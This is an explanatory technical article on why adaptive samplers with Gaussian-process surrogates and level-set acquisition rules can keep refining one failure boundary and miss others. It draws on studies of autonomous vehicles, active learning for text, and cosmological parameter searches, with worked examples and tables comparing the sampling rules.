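# Why adaptive samplers keep refining one failure boundary and miss others

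## How adaptive samplers search for the boundary between success and failure

An adaptive sampler is any procedure that chooses each new test scenario from the results of earlier ones. Engineers use adaptive samplers when each simulation run is slow or expensive, usually to find out where a system stops working. They have applied the method to driverless cars, underwater vehicles, aircraft wings and spacesuits. After a few initial runs, a statistical model of the results scores the untried scenarios, and the sampler runs a high-scoring one next. Once the sampler has found one boundary between success and failure, it may keep testing along that boundary until the budget runs out and never try the others.

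### A vehicle, an obstacle and a limited number of runs

*Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems* (Mullins, 2018) gives an example in which an unmanned underwater vehicle has to travel from a launch point to a goal and then to a recovery point. The area contains one five-sided obstacle, and the tester varies only its position. Each position is one scenario, and together the positions form a two-dimensional scenario space. Over much of that space, a small shift of the obstacle has no important effect. In some places, though, a small shift sends the vehicle down a different path and it fails to reach the goal. A failure region is a connected set of scenarios in which the system fails, and its edge is a failure boundary.

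Batsch, Daneshkhah and colleagues (2019), in *Performance Boundary Identification for the Evaluation of Automated Vehicles*, simulated a radar-equipped car approaching the slow tail of a traffic jam in a bend. At about 47 km/h, with a radar cone 11.4 degrees wide, the car hit the vehicle in front. With a cone of 13.3 degrees and almost the same speeds, it did not, so a failure boundary lies between the two scenarios.

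Testers look for boundaries because they cannot run enough simulations to look everywhere. Mullins points out that a simulated mission can last several hours and that some vehicle software cannot run faster than real time. In *Two-stage Design for Failure Probability Estimation with Gaussian Process Surrogates*, Booth and Renganathan (2025) design their method for budgets in the hundreds of runs. Purely random testing needs far more runs. In *Entropy-based adaptive design for contour finding and estimating reliability*, Cole, Gramacy and colleagues (2021) calculate that it takes about 100 million random runs to estimate a failure probability of one in 10,000 with a typical error of one in a million.

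A tester learns little from a run deep inside a region where the vehicle almost surely succeeds or almost surely fails. A pair of runs on either side of a boundary shows which change in conditions altered the outcome. Mullins adds that such runs are the most sensitive to changes in the software, so they are useful for comparing versions. He also argues against testing only under the worst conditions, since a system may have failure regions under conditions nobody would consider bad.

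These samplers map boundaries in simulation, but *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) cautions that a scenario that looks safe there may still fail on the real machine. Even a complete map of the simulated boundaries could therefore miss real failures.

### The sampling loop

Most adaptive samplers follow the same steps.

1. **Seed samples.** The tester runs a first set of scenarios, chosen at random or evenly spread. A common choice is the Latin hypercube, which cuts each parameter's range into equal intervals and places one sample in every interval. Cole and colleagues mostly start with ten samples per parameter.
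2. **Fitting.** The sampler fits a surrogate, a cheap statistical model of the simulator, to all the runs made so far.
3. **Scoring.** An acquisition function gives each candidate scenario a score, computed from the surrogate alone. This step needs no simulator run.
4. **Running.** The simulator runs the scenario with the highest score, or a batch of high scorers.
5. **Refitting.** The new result joins the data, the sampler refits the surrogate, and the loop returns to scoring until the budget runs out or a stopping criterion applies.

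In practice, a sampler scores only some of the possible scenarios. Mullins draws more random proposals than he needs for a batch and keeps the best. Cole and colleagues score a small, evenly spread set of candidates, then climb from the best of them to a nearby peak of the score. The peak they reach therefore depends partly on where the candidates happen to fall. Cole and colleagues consider this an advantage, because a surrogate is sometimes overconfident about a boundary it has misplaced, and a little randomness can move the search elsewhere.

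### What the Gaussian process computes

The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process, which gives a predicted value and a standard deviation for every untested scenario. Each scenario's outcome must be expressed as a number. For the underwater vehicle, this could be its closest distance to the goal, with failure defined as a distance above some threshold.

Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in the chapter *Regression* of their textbook *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, define a Gaussian process as a collection of random variables, any finite number of which have a joint Gaussian distribution. Here the variables are the simulator's outputs, one for each possible scenario. Suppose that *n* runs have returned outputs, collected in a vector **y**, and that the simulator gives the same answer every time it runs the same scenario. With the outputs centred on zero, the prediction for an untested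 scenario *x* is

μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ **y**

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ k(x)

where μ is the predicted value and σ² the variance, the square of the standard deviation. K is an *n*-by-*n* table of the covariances between the runs already made. The vector k(x) holds the *n* covariances between the untested scenario and each of those runs. Every one of these numbers comes from a formula called the kernel. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel:

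k(x, x′) = s² exp(−|x − x′|² / 2ℓ²)

The parameter s² is the variance of the output before any run, and ℓ is the length-scale, which Rasmussen and Williams describe informally as roughly the distance one has to move before the output can change significantly. The correlation between the outputs of two scenarios is 0.61 when they are one length-scale apart, 0.14 at two, and 0.01 at three. The length-scale sets how far in scenario space one result affects predictions about others.

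For example, after a single run with output *y*, the predicted value at a distance *d* from that run is y·exp(−d²/2ℓ²) and the variance is s²(1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²)). The standard deviation is therefore 47% of its original value half a length-scale away and 99% two length-scales away.

The measured output *y* appears in the predicted value but not in the variance. The general formula shows that this holds for any number of runs, and Rasmussen and Williams note that the variance depends only on the inputs. Some samplers use this property. *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* (Betti, Chatzi and Tiso, 2026) describes how Gaussian-process methods use it to assemble a batch. The sampler picks one scenario, updates the standard deviation as if the run had already happened, and picks the next, before the simulator returns any results.

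As long as the kernel parameters stay fixed, a surprising result does not make the surrogate less certain. A failure where the model predicted success by a wide margin lowers the standard deviation around it by exactly as much as the expected success would have. Results then affect the search only by moving the predicted value towards or away from the threshold, and only within a few length-scales of the run. Most samplers, however, re-estimate the kernel parameters from the outputs at each refit, and a new length-scale changes the standard deviation everywhere.

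Acquisition functions built to find boundaries, known as level-set acquisition functions, give high scores where the predicted value is close to the threshold, where the standard deviation is large, or both. The predicted value is always close to the threshold along a boundary the sampler has already located, and nothing in the score ranks a new boundary above an old one. Booth and Renganathan illustrate these scores with a two-dimensional test function that has four separate failure regions. After 20 seed samples and 30 adaptive ones, high scores lay mostly near the failure boundaries or far from any sample, and they remark that any of the peaks would be a reasonable next choice.

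### Lock-in and useful refinement

Lock-in is continued sampling at a boundary already located while at least one other boundary remains unvisited. Continued sampling can be useful, because the first two runs on either side of a boundary locate it only to within the gap between them, and a boundary that bends needs samples all along its length. These runs are useful if the system has a single failure region, but the same runs in the same order are lock-in if it has a second region that the sampler has not visited. A tester cannot distinguish the two cases by reading the log of runs, because the log has no data from the part of the scenario space where the second region would be.

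Some lock-in would end with more runs. With fixed kernel parameters, each run near the known boundary lowers the standard deviation there and doesn't raise it anywhere else. If the acquisition function gives the standard deviation enough weight, a distant scenario will eventually have the highest score, so the lock-in only delays the search of other regions.

The simplest way to lock a sampler in permanently, however many runs it gets, is to restrict where it may sample. *ROBOGATE* (2026), a procedure for testing robot control software, works in two stages. The first spreads its runs evenly. The procedure then divides each parameter's range into ten bins, keeps the bins in which 30% to 70% of runs succeeded, and confines the second stage's 10,000 runs to the volume where the kept bins of all the parameters overlap. Suppose every run fails in a region one bin wide in each of two parameters,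 and all other runs in those bins succeed. About a tenth of the runs in either bin will fail, so the success rate is about 90% and the second stage leaves the region out. If the first stage also happened to miss the region, the second stage would not find it even with ten million runs.

A sampler that can move its search elsewhere may still miss boundaries. In *High-dimensional Level Set Estimation with Trust Regions and Double Acquisition Functions*, Ngo, Phan Trong and colleagues (2026) use one acquisition function to refine the boundary inside several small boxes and another to place a new box elsewhere whenever an old one has shrunk too far. They prove that the algorithm replaces, within a bounded number of steps, any box that stays wholly on one side of the threshold according to the surrogate's confidence bounds. The proof does not cover boxes that straddle a boundary, and the algorithm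 is designed to keep such boxes. If every box settled on the same boundary, the rule for placing new ones would not be triggered.

A sampler limited to 200 runs will miss a boundary that it would need 300 runs to find, just as it will miss one that it would never find. The difference still matters when choosing a remedy, because adding runs helps only in the first case.

### Measuring what the search missed

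An accurate map of one failure boundary gives no evidence about a second one far away. At five length-scales, the squared-exponential correlation is about four in a million, so runs around the first boundary leave the prediction at the second almost unchanged from its value before any testing. If that starting value is on the success side of the threshold, the surrogate predicts that the whole distant region passes. The two failures may also have unrelated causes. For example, an underwater vehicle can get stuck behind an obstacle in one part of the scenario space and run out of battery on the way home in another.

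A surrogate can miss an entire failure region and still have high overall accuracy. Suppose two failure regions each take up 0.5% of the scenario space, and the surrogate maps one perfectly and misses the other completely. It labels 99.5% of scenarios correctly but finds only half of the failures.

Two other measures show the gap. Sensitivity is the share of truly failing scenarios that the surrogate labels as failing, which is 50% in this example. It has to be read alongside the share of passing scenarios that the surrogate labels correctly, because a model that labels everything as failing has perfect sensitivity. Coverage is the share of the true boundary that has samples within a stated distance, so it depends on where the runs were, not on the surrogate's labels. The two measures also weigh small regions differently, because sensitivity depends on a region's area and coverage on the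 length of its boundary. If one circular failure region has three times the radius of another, a sampler that maps the large one perfectly and misses the small one has a sensitivity of 90% but a coverage of only 75%.

Both measures can be calculated only when the true answer is known. To compute sensitivity, Cole and colleagues checked their surrogates against five to ten million test points. They could run that many because their simulators were short formulas. At one hour per run, ten million runs would take one computer more than 1,100 years. Mullins collected over 800,000 valid runs of a realistic underwater mission with each of two search methods but could not calculate coverage, because nobody knew where the true boundaries were.

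Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *An Interaction-aware Evaluation Method for Highly Automated Vehicles*, propose a measure that does not require knowing the true failure regions. They draw a ball of fixed radius around every failing test and take the total volume that the balls cover, counting overlaps once. The measure can fairly compare two samplers on the same vehicle, but it does not show what fraction of the total failure volume either has found. When the covered volume stops growing, the sampler may have found every failure region, or it may be adding tests to one it has already found.

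Three features of the loop may lock the sampler onto one boundary. The scoring rule may keep ranking scenarios near the known boundary highest. A misestimated length-scale can make the surrogate underestimate uncertainty in untested regions. The seed samples may also all miss a failure region, leaving the surrogate with no evidence of failures there.

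## The first random samples: a region that is never queried

Badly placed seed samples can cause lock-in even with a very simple surrogate. *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning* (Dasgupta and Hsu, 2008) gives a one-dimensional example, and Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* uses it again to explain which learners avoid the problem. Active learning is the machine-learning term for adaptive sampling when the results are labels. A query is a request for a label, which in simulation testing means running one scenario.

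### Four groups on a line

The data lie on a line in four groups, which hold 45%, 5%, 5% and 45% of the points from left to right. In testing terms, each point is a scenario. The first group passes and the second fails. In the third group, the left half passes and the right half fails. The fourth group fails. The learner can only choose a threshold, labelling every point to its left as passing and the rest as failing. At each step, it fits the threshold to the labels so far and queries the unlabelled point closest to that threshold.

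Suppose the groups occupy positions 0–40, 42–44, 48–52 and 60–100, and the learner puts its threshold halfway between the highest pass and the lowest failure. The two outer groups hold 90% of the data, so ten random seeds all come from them 35% of the time. If the highest passing seed is at 39 and the lowest failing seed is at 61, the threshold starts at 50, inside the third group. The learner queries a point at 49.9, which passes, and the threshold moves to about 55.5. The closest unlabelled point is now at 52, the right-hand end of the third group, and it fails. The threshold then stays between the pass at 49.9 and the failure at 52, so every later query falls in the third group.

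The threshold converges to 50, where the learner wrongly passes the whole second group, an error of 5%. A threshold at 41 would misclassify only the passing half of the third group, an error of 2.5%. More labels don't help, because each one only narrows the gap around 50 and none comes from the second group. A learner that labelled points at random would eventually do better, since one label in 20 would come from that group.

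Whether every query falls in the third group "forever", as Dasgupta writes, depends on how the learner fits its threshold. If the first query had been at 50.1 and failed, the halfway rule would have moved the threshold to about 44.6, and the next query would have landed in the second group. With a fitting method that shifts the threshold only slightly after each label, the queries would have stayed in the third group.

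A Gaussian process can represent several boundaries at once, and its standard deviation stays high far from any sample. The acquisition function determines how much this helps, because the entropy rule and the straddle rule use the standard deviation differently.

### The odds of missing a region

Suppose a failure region takes up a share *v* of the scenario space, and the tester draws *m* seeds independently and uniformly. Each seed misses the region with probability 1 − *v*, so all of them miss it with probability (1 − *v*)^*m*.

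| Region's share of the space | Chance that 10 seeds miss | Chance that 20 seeds miss | Chance that 50 seeds miss | Seeds for a 95% chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 12% | 0.5% | 29 |
| 5% | 60% | 36% | 8% | 59 |
| 1% | 90% | 82% | 61% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 98% | 95% | 2,995 |

For small regions, the last column is close to 3 divided by *v*.

The odds are worse when there are several regions to find. With four separate regions that each fill 5% of the space, 20 seeds hit all four only 15% of the time, and it takes 86 seeds to have a 95% chance of hitting them all. Adding parameters can also shrink the fraction of the space a region fills. A region that spans 30% of each parameter's range fills 9% of a two-parameter space but only 0.07% of a six-parameter one. At ten seeds per parameter, the number Cole and colleagues mostly use, uniform seeds would miss that region 15%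 of the time with two parameters and 96% of the time with six.

Spreading the seeds evenly helps a little. A Latin hypercube of 20 seeds in two parameters divides each parameter's range into 20 intervals. A square region spanning four intervals in each parameter covers 4% of the space. The Latin hypercube misses this region 38% of the time, compared with 44% for 20 independent seeds.

### Missed clusters in text

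*Improving Active Learning Recall via Disjunctive Boolean Constraints* (Velipasaoglu, Schütze and Pedersen, 2007) describes this problem in text classification and calls it the missed cluster effect. If the relevant documents form several clusters, uncertainty sampling can keep refining the boundary of a cluster it has already found and miss others. In a collection of Reuters news stories, the paper reports, about a third of relevant documents were in missed clusters after 100 rounds of active learning.

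Each search started from five relevant and five irrelevant documents. For one news category, 200 rounds produced a classifier that found 54% of the relevant documents (its recall, or sensitivity), while a classifier trained on all the labelled data found 77%. The actively trained classifier was still right about 83% of the documents it marked as relevant, so someone checking only those would have had little reason to suspect that it had missed many others.

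In an earlier paper, *Performance thresholding in practical text classification* (2006), the same three researchers presented evidence that no general and efficient method can remove the bias from an actively chosen training set and tell which classes the classifier has learned. They also described some situations where active learning still succeeds.

These results do not separate the effect of the seeds from that of the later queries. Tomanek, Laws and colleagues (2009) varied the seeds directly in *On Proper Unit Selection in Active Learning*. Their learner had to mark two kinds of names in text, one common and one rare. They built a test collection in which no sentence contained both kinds and only 7% contained the rare one. Each search began with 20 sentences. A random set of that size has no example of the rare kind about 23% of the time, and some of their random sets had none.

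In runs that began with sentences containing no names, the learner learned the common kind of name but missed the rare kind for more than 4,000 words when it queried single words, and for almost 30,000 when it queried whole sentences. The classifier was confident but wrong about the rare names until it labeled a few of them as the common kind with low confidence and queried them. It then learned the rare kind quickly, but a tester with a smaller budget would have stopped before that happened.

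The outcome was different in a collection of biomedical texts, where 26% of the sentences with a common name also contained a rare one. There, the learner that queried whole sentences picked up both kinds at about the same pace, even when its seeds contained no rare names. Each query also brought in some words that the scoring rule had not selected, and the learner found rare names among them.

### The inner border of a ring

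In *Active learning BSM parameter spaces*, Goodsell and Joury (2022) use an adaptive sampler to find which parameter values a new theory of particle physics allows. They first tried it on ten two-dimensional shapes, with a neural network as the surrogate. Each search started from 1,000 random points and added 100 at a time up to 20,000. These settings worked for seven shapes, including one made of separate blobs. On a ring, the sampler found the outer border but missed the inner one until they raised the number of random starting points to 5,000. Of the other two shapes, one needed 5,000 starting points and the other needed 8,000.

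The formula for missed seeds probably doesn't explain the result on the ring. If the hole covered even 1% of the area, 1,000 random points would all miss it in only about one search in 23,000. More likely, some seeds landed in the hole and the network smoothed over them. Goodsell and Joury also retrained the network on the full data twice as often for the ring, to stop it from giving new points too much weight, so the extra seeds may not account for all of the improvement.

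The sampler always draws a tenth of its candidate points at random, but a random candidate in the hole gets a low score if the network confidently labels the hole as part of the ring. The share of each batch that bypasses the score is twice the network's error rate on its training data. A small hole contributes few errors, so fewer points bypass the score as the rest of the map improves.

### Seed counts in recent failure searches

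When the simulator returns a number that changes gradually towards the threshold, it matters less if every seed misses a region. *Inner optimizers in active-learning Kriging reliability analysis* (Yeh, 2026) compared ways of finding the highest-scoring scenario, giving every method the same seeds. One test problem had 100 parameters and four failure regions, the smallest with a probability of about 2.3 in 10,000. A set of 101 random seeds misses that region 98% of the time. Only seven of the 20 seed sets had a sample near the edge of every region.

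Yet four of the five methods estimated the probability of each of the four regions to within a factor of two in all 20 runs. The output in this problem decreases linearly towards each region, which probably let the Gaussian process predict failures beyond the seeds. The fifth method, which climbs to a peak of the score from several starting points, got at least one region wrong in 14 runs. All five methods started from the same seeds, so the difference came from the search that followed.

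On three smaller problems, where runs started from 12 or 21 seeds, the climbing method got at least one region wrong in 59 of 60 runs. A method that chose from a fixed pool of random scenarios did much better, but still left a region unsampled in five of 60 runs. Across all methods and problems, Yeh counted 198 runs with at least one badly estimated region, and all of them underestimated the total probability of failure. Seventeen of these runs passed the stopping test anyway, with estimates 11% to 62% too low.

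Starting a search from more seeds can affect the variety of failures it finds more than the number. In driving simulations with 100 samples, *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* compared searches that started from 5, 10, 20 and 50 seeds. Between 5 and 50 seeds, the share of failing samples rose only from 27% to 30%, while a measure of spread, based on distances between scenarios, rose from 0.58 to 1.10. According to the paper, a larger budget can make up for too few seeds. With 20 seeds and a budget of 140 samples, the share of failures reached 33%, but the spread was 0.80, still below the 1.10 for 50 seeds and 100 samples.

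An evenly spaced start can miss regions too. In *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026) tested a controller that spins a reversing car through 180 degrees. They ran all 1,152 combinations of conditions on a grid, and the car performed acceptably in 195. Their adaptive search begins at the corners of the grid, adds points near its centre, and halves the distance between any two results that disagree. It used 631 trials, more than half the grid, and found 181 of the 195 acceptable combinations but missed two sparse islands. A random sample of 631 combinations would miss any given island of seven less than once in 200 attempts.

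*Active Learning with Adaptive Non-Stationary Kernel for Continuous-Fidelity Surrogate Models* (2025), however, reports that the choice of seeds strongly affected the estimates of the surrogate's parameters, including its length-scales, but not its final predictions. But this result concerns overall prediction accuracy, not sensitivity.

### Learners that keep every consistent hypothesis

The learner in the four-group example goes wrong because it commits to a single threshold. Dasgupta points out that some learners instead keep every classifier consistent with the labels so far, a set called the version space, and query a point whenever two classifiers in the set disagree about it.

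With seeds at 39 and 61, every threshold between them remains possible. When a point from the second group comes up, say at 43, it fails under thresholds to its left and passes under thresholds to its right. The learner therefore queries it, however far it is from the middle of the range. Points come up at random, so one in 20 belongs to the second group.

CAL, the simplest learner of this kind, works only if some classifier makes no mistakes. In the four-group example every threshold makes some mistakes, so the version space would soon be empty. A later algorithm, DHM, keeps every classifier whose error on the points seen so far is within a margin of the lowest, and the margin shrinks as data accumulate. A threshold at 50 has 2.5 percentage points more error than one at 41, so DHM keeps both until it has enough data to detect that difference. DHM also fills in a label for every point it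 doesn't query, which keeps the training data representative of the whole population.

In theory, DHM needs far fewer labels than random labelling to learn a threshold on a line. Let ν be the lowest error any classifier in the set can reach, and ε the extra error the tester will accept. Leaving out constants and slowly growing factors, DHM needs about 2(log²(1/ε) + ν²/ε²) labels, while random labelling needs 1/ε + ν/ε². If ν is 2.5% and ε is 0.1%, DHM needs roughly 1,300 labels and random labelling roughly 26,000.

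The savings shrink when the learner has to find a small region first. Dasgupta considers classifiers that label a single interval of the line as positive. In testing, the interval would be one failure region containing a share *v* of the scenarios. Until a query lands in it, a short interval could lie almost anywhere between the samples, so the surviving classifiers disagree nearly everywhere and the learner has to query nearly every point that comes up. The version space keeps the learner searching, but no faster than random sampling would, and the first hit takes 1/*v* queries on average, or 100 for a region of 1%. If the classifiers can have any number of positive regions of any size, another region could always be hidden between the samples, so the learner can never rule out failure at points it hasn't queried.

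Dasgupta also notes that DHM queries far too many points when the statistical bounds that set its margin are very loose, as they often are. To see what tighter bounds could achieve, he ran it on a ten-dimensional problem with an ideal margin, calculated from the true answer. It queried fewer than 70 of 500 points, but it did no better than random labelling until the error had fallen to about 8%, when the lowest possible error was 5%.

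Dasgupta and Hsu propose a different remedy. Their algorithm arranges the unlabelled data in a tree of clusters, queries random points within each cluster, and splits clusters whose labels are mixed. Because the queries are random, the algorithm can estimate how many points in each cluster it has mislabelled, and it doesn't ignore the second group without evidence. It can still waste queries. If half the data form a cluster with evenly mixed labels that no split can separate, the algorithm queries it ten times as often as an equally large cluster where 5% of the labels are in the minority, even if splitting the second cluster would remove all its errors. The method also works best when the clusters match the labels. Scenarios spread evenly over a range of parameters form no natural clusters, so the tree only divides up the space, and a small failure region inside one of its cells is found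 only when a random query lands in that region.

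## Scoring rules compared on a winding boundary

Even with well-placed seeds, a sampler can get stuck on a boundary it has already located if its acquisition function keeps giving the highest score to scenarios there. *Active Learning For Identifying Function Threshold Boundaries* (Bryan, Schneider and colleagues, 2005) gave an early direct demonstration. It compared six ways of choosing the next run by counting the runs each one needed, with the same surrogate and test functions. On both two-dimensional functions, the entropy rule did far worse than choosing at random.

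### What each score measures

The rules use only the Gaussian process's predicted value μ and standard deviation σ at the scenario being scored. If the threshold is *t*, the surrogate's probability that the output lies above it is

p = Φ((μ − t) / σ)

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*.

| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Misclassification probability | the smaller of p and 1 − p |
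| Entropy | −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) |
| Variance | σ² |
| Entropy × variance | the entropy score times σ² |
| Misclassification × standard deviation | the misclassification score times σ |
| Straddle | 1.96σ minus the distance between μ and t |

Misclassification probability and entropy rise and fall together, so they always pick the same scenario. Both depend only on the distance from μ to the threshold, divided by σ. Where μ equals the threshold, that ratio is zero and the entropy is 1 bit, whether σ is 0.001 or 10. The variance rule does not use the threshold and picks the scenario with the largest σ.

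The two products and the straddle rule give high scores to scenarios whose predicted values are uncertain and close to the threshold. A straddle score is positive only if the threshold lies within the surrogate's 95% interval, which extends 1.96 standard deviations on either side of the predicted value.

### Two candidates

Suppose the threshold is 0 and positive values mean success. Candidate A lies on the known boundary, with a predicted value of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Candidate B lies in untested space, with a predicted value of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, so the surrogate gives it a 16% chance of failing.

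| Rule | Score of A | Score of B | Choice | Returns to A when B's standard deviation falls below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassification probability | 0.50 | 0.16 | A | – |
| Entropy | 1.00 | 0.63 | A | – |
| Variance | 0.0025 | 1.00 | B | 0.05 |
| Entropy × variance | 0.0025 | 0.63 | B | 0.35 |
| Misclassification × standard deviation | 0.025 | 0.16 | B | 0.58 |
| Straddle | 0.10 | 0.96 | B | 0.56 |

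The entropy rule picks A however uncertain B is. Raising B's standard deviation to 100 would bring its probability of success close to, but not exactly to, one half, so A would still have the higher score. Another run near A lowers the standard deviation at A, but doesn't lower the entropy as long as the predicted value stays at 0.

The straddle rule picks B first. Suppose runs near B then shrink the standard deviation there and leave everything else unchanged. The scores of A and B are equal when 1.96σ − 1 = 0.098, or σ = 0.56. Below that, the rule switches to A, although the surrogate still gives B a failure probability of nearly 4%. Entropy × variance keeps picking B until B's failure probability is about 0.2%.

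The straddle rule can also ignore B from the start. If B's predicted value were 2 instead of 1, its score would be −0.04. A scenario exactly on the predicted boundary never scores below zero, so the rule would choose that scenario over B however many times the sampler had already run it. Setting the length-scale too long has a similar effect, because it makes B's standard deviation too small.

In *Evaluating Gaussian Process Metamodels and Sequential Designs for Noisy Level Set Estimation*, Lyu, Binois and Ludkovski (2018) treat the 1.96 as an adjustable weight. They argue that it should grow during the search so that the sampler doesn't get trapped where the predicted value is closest to the threshold. With a weight of 3, which they cite from earlier work, B would score 1 even with a predicted value of 2, while A would score only 0.15. They also cite the formula √log(*Nn*²) for *N* candidate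 scenarios and *n* runs. With 1,000 candidates, it gives a weight of 3.4 after 10 runs and 4.0 after 100.

### Runs needed on three functions

The first test function of Bryan and colleagues has two inputs:

f(x, y) = sin(10x) + cos(4y) − cos(3xy), with x from 0 to 1 and y from 0 to 2

The first function has two inputs and a threshold of 0. Its boundary winds through the space in several pieces, and in one area the output stays close to the threshold and changes slowly. Elsewhere the output is far from the threshold, which makes wasted runs easy to spot. The second function also has two inputs, but its output jumps. The third is a four-dimensional sinusoid that extends the first.

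At each step, the sampler drew 1,000 candidates at random and ran the one with the highest score. Bryan and colleagues counted the runs needed for the surrogate to label 99% of test points correctly, or 95% for the four-dimensional function. They classed a rule as not converging if it needed more than 10,000 runs. They also repeated the first test with only 31 candidates per step.

| Rule | First function | First function, 31 candidates | Function with jumps | Four dimensions |
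|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 617 ± 158 | 617 ± 158 | 7,727 ± 987 | 6,254 ± 364 |
| Entropy | did not converge | did not converge | did not converge | 6,121 ± 1,740 |
| Variance | 207 ± 7 | 229 ± 9 | 4,306 ± 573 | 2,320 ± 57 |
| Entropy × variance | 117 ± 5 | 138 ± 6 | 1,621 ± 201 | 1,210 ± 43 |
| Misclassification × standard deviation | 113 ± 11 | 129 ± 14 | 740 ± 117 | 1,362 ± 89 |
| Straddle | 106 ± 5 | 123 ± 6 | 963 ± 136 | 1,265 ± 94 |

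On the first function, the entropy rule needed at least 16 times as many runs as random choice and 94 times as many as straddle. Bryan and colleagues explain that once the rule finds a point near the boundary, it keeps choosing nearby points and doesn't explore the rest of the space. The area where the output changes slowly may have made this worse, because the surrogate can predict values near the threshold across a wide patch there.

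Straddle needed the fewest runs on the first function, but the two products needed only slightly more. On the function with jumps, misclassification × standard deviation needed fewer runs than straddle, and in four dimensions entropy × variance did slightly better. Including the standard deviation as a separate term therefore matters more than the exact formula. The variance rule, which has only that term, needed about twice as many runs as straddle on the first function. It spread its runs evenly over the space and located the boundary less accurately.

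These counts don't show that the faster rules found every piece of the boundary, since a surrogate could reach the 99% target and still miss a region that covers as much as 1% of the space.

### The exception in four dimensions

In four dimensions, the entropy rule did reach the target, with about as many samples as random choice needed. Bryan and colleagues write that the relative performance of the rules remained unchanged, but don't explain this exception.

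The lower accuracy target may be part of the reason. The candidates were also sparser. A thousand random points are roughly equivalent to a grid with 32 points per axis in two dimensions, but fewer than six per axis in four dimensions. When candidates are sparse, the one with the highest entropy may lie some distance from the predicted boundary and in a different part of the space at each step, so the choice becomes partly random.

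Bryan and colleagues used 31 candidates in the repeated two-dimensional test to imitate the density in four dimensions. The entropy rule still didn't converge, so sparse candidates can't be the whole explanation. The shape of the boundary may also matter. It is a set of curves in two dimensions but a three-dimensional surface in four, so candidates near it can be far apart.

The number of runs needed also varied much more under the entropy rule than under random choice, with a spread of 1,740 runs against 364. Some searches probably explored well by luck while others got stuck. On average, the entropy rule still needed almost five times as many runs as straddle.

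### A region that a grid missed

Bryan and colleagues then applied straddle to a real simulator. It takes seven parameters describing the universe and predicts the temperature variations in the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the early universe. Each run took about three minutes. They wanted to map the parameter values whose predictions fit the measurements.

An earlier grid search by other researchers used 5.6 million points, of which 2,118 fell in one region that fits and 2,825 in another. The straddle search used about 600,000 points and placed 16,055 in the first region, 9,634 in the second, and 5,488 in a third where the grid had none.

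The straddle rule may not be the only reason the search found the third region. Some of the several hundred thousand random runs at the start may have landed there before Bryan and colleagues applied the rule. They also fitted their surrogate to the size of the misfit instead of the confidence level, which is zero for most parameter values and so can't distinguish a poor fit from a terrible one. The misfit gave the surrogate information about which direction led to a better fit.

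### Oversampling the edges

Rules that weight the standard deviation heavily have the opposite fault: they can use much of the budget at the edges of the scenario space, where parameters are at their minimum or maximum. Bryan and colleagues note this tendency for the variance rule and warn that straddle shares it.

This happens because a scenario in the interior can have samples on every side, while one at an edge has them only on the inner side. For example, if samples lie two length-scales apart along a line and the kernel is squared-exponential, the standard deviation midway between two samples is 59% of its value before sampling. At the edge of the space, one length-scale beyond the last sample, it is 79%, although the nearest sample is just as close.

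A run at the edge is also less informative, because half of the area around it lies outside the space. The problem grows with the number of parameters. If the edge zone is the outer 5% at each end of every parameter's range, it fills 19% of a two-parameter space, 34% of a four-parameter space and 52% of a seven-parameter space.

*Boundary Variance Inflation Causes Acquisition Bias in Gaussian Processes* (2026) measured the effect on functions with two, three and four parameters, starting from 35, 40 and 50 runs. In 1,000 searches on each function, the scenarios chosen by the variance rule clustered at the edges. The bias persisted when the sampler estimated the kernel parameters from the data.

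Lyu and colleagues found strong edge effects with two other rules. In a two-parameter example with a noisy simulator, which gives different answers when it repeats a scenario, about 45% of the 150 runs fell along the edges. One of these rules, targeted mean squared error, multiplies σ² by the probability density that the surrogate assigns to the threshold. In the two-candidate example, it would score A at 0.02 and B at 0.24.

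The other rule, cSUR, scores a scenario by how much one run there should lower that scenario's misclassification probability. Exactly on the predicted boundary, that probability is one half before and after the run, so the score is zero. The rule therefore samples on both sides of the boundary but not on it. If the simulator has no noise, one run determines the label, so the score equals the misclassification probability everywhere except on the boundary. cSUR would then pick a scenario just beside A rather than B.

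The straddle rule with an adjustable weight put most of its runs near the predicted boundary and few at the edges, despite the warning from Bryan and colleagues. Noise probably contributed, because it makes the standard deviation fall more slowly along the boundary, which keeps straddle scores there high.

### Later comparisons

Lyu and colleagues compared the adjustable straddle rule, targeted mean squared error, cSUR and a rule that averages over the whole space. They tested each rule on functions with one, two and six parameters, using four surrogates and four kinds of noise, for 16 combinations per function. They left out misclassification probability because it equals one half everywhere along the predicted boundary and so has no single highest point.

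With one parameter, the adjustable straddle rule had the lowest average error in five combinations and the averaging rule in only one. With two parameters, the adjustable straddle rule was best in eight combinations and the averaging rule in three. But with six parameters, the averaging rule was best in 11 combinations and the adjustable straddle rule in five.

The weight in the straddle rule made little difference. With two parameters, mild noise and an ordinary Gaussian process, weights of 0.5, 1.96 and 10 gave average errors of 1.87%, 1.82% and 2.09%. But the test function's output rises steadily along one parameter, so it can't have an isolated failure region in the middle of the space. A test like this can show how much accuracy is lost to extra exploration, but not whether that exploration would find a second, isolated boundary.

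Label uncertainty can fail even when there is only one boundary, if that boundary winds. Betti and colleagues tested a rule that picks the candidates closest to the boundary predicted by a support vector machine, a type of classifier. They used three wavy boundaries, each in one piece, and averaged the results over 200 sets of seeds. The rule eventually worked well on the gentlest curve. On the two more winding ones, the largest gap between the true and predicted boundaries was bigger than with random sampling. The rule tended to sample the same stretches repeatedly and miss others entirely.

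Betti and colleagues also tested straddle on simulators whose output jumps. One simulates a ball that rolls over a landscape and comes to rest in one of two hollows. Straddle did well early on, but it never reached an F1 score of 0.97 with 250 runs. The F1 score combines sensitivity with the share of positive labels that are correct. Betti and colleagues think the Gaussian process could not represent the jump accurately. Jumps may also have slowed straddle in the tests by Bryan and colleagues, where it needed nine times as many runs on a function with jumps as on their first function.

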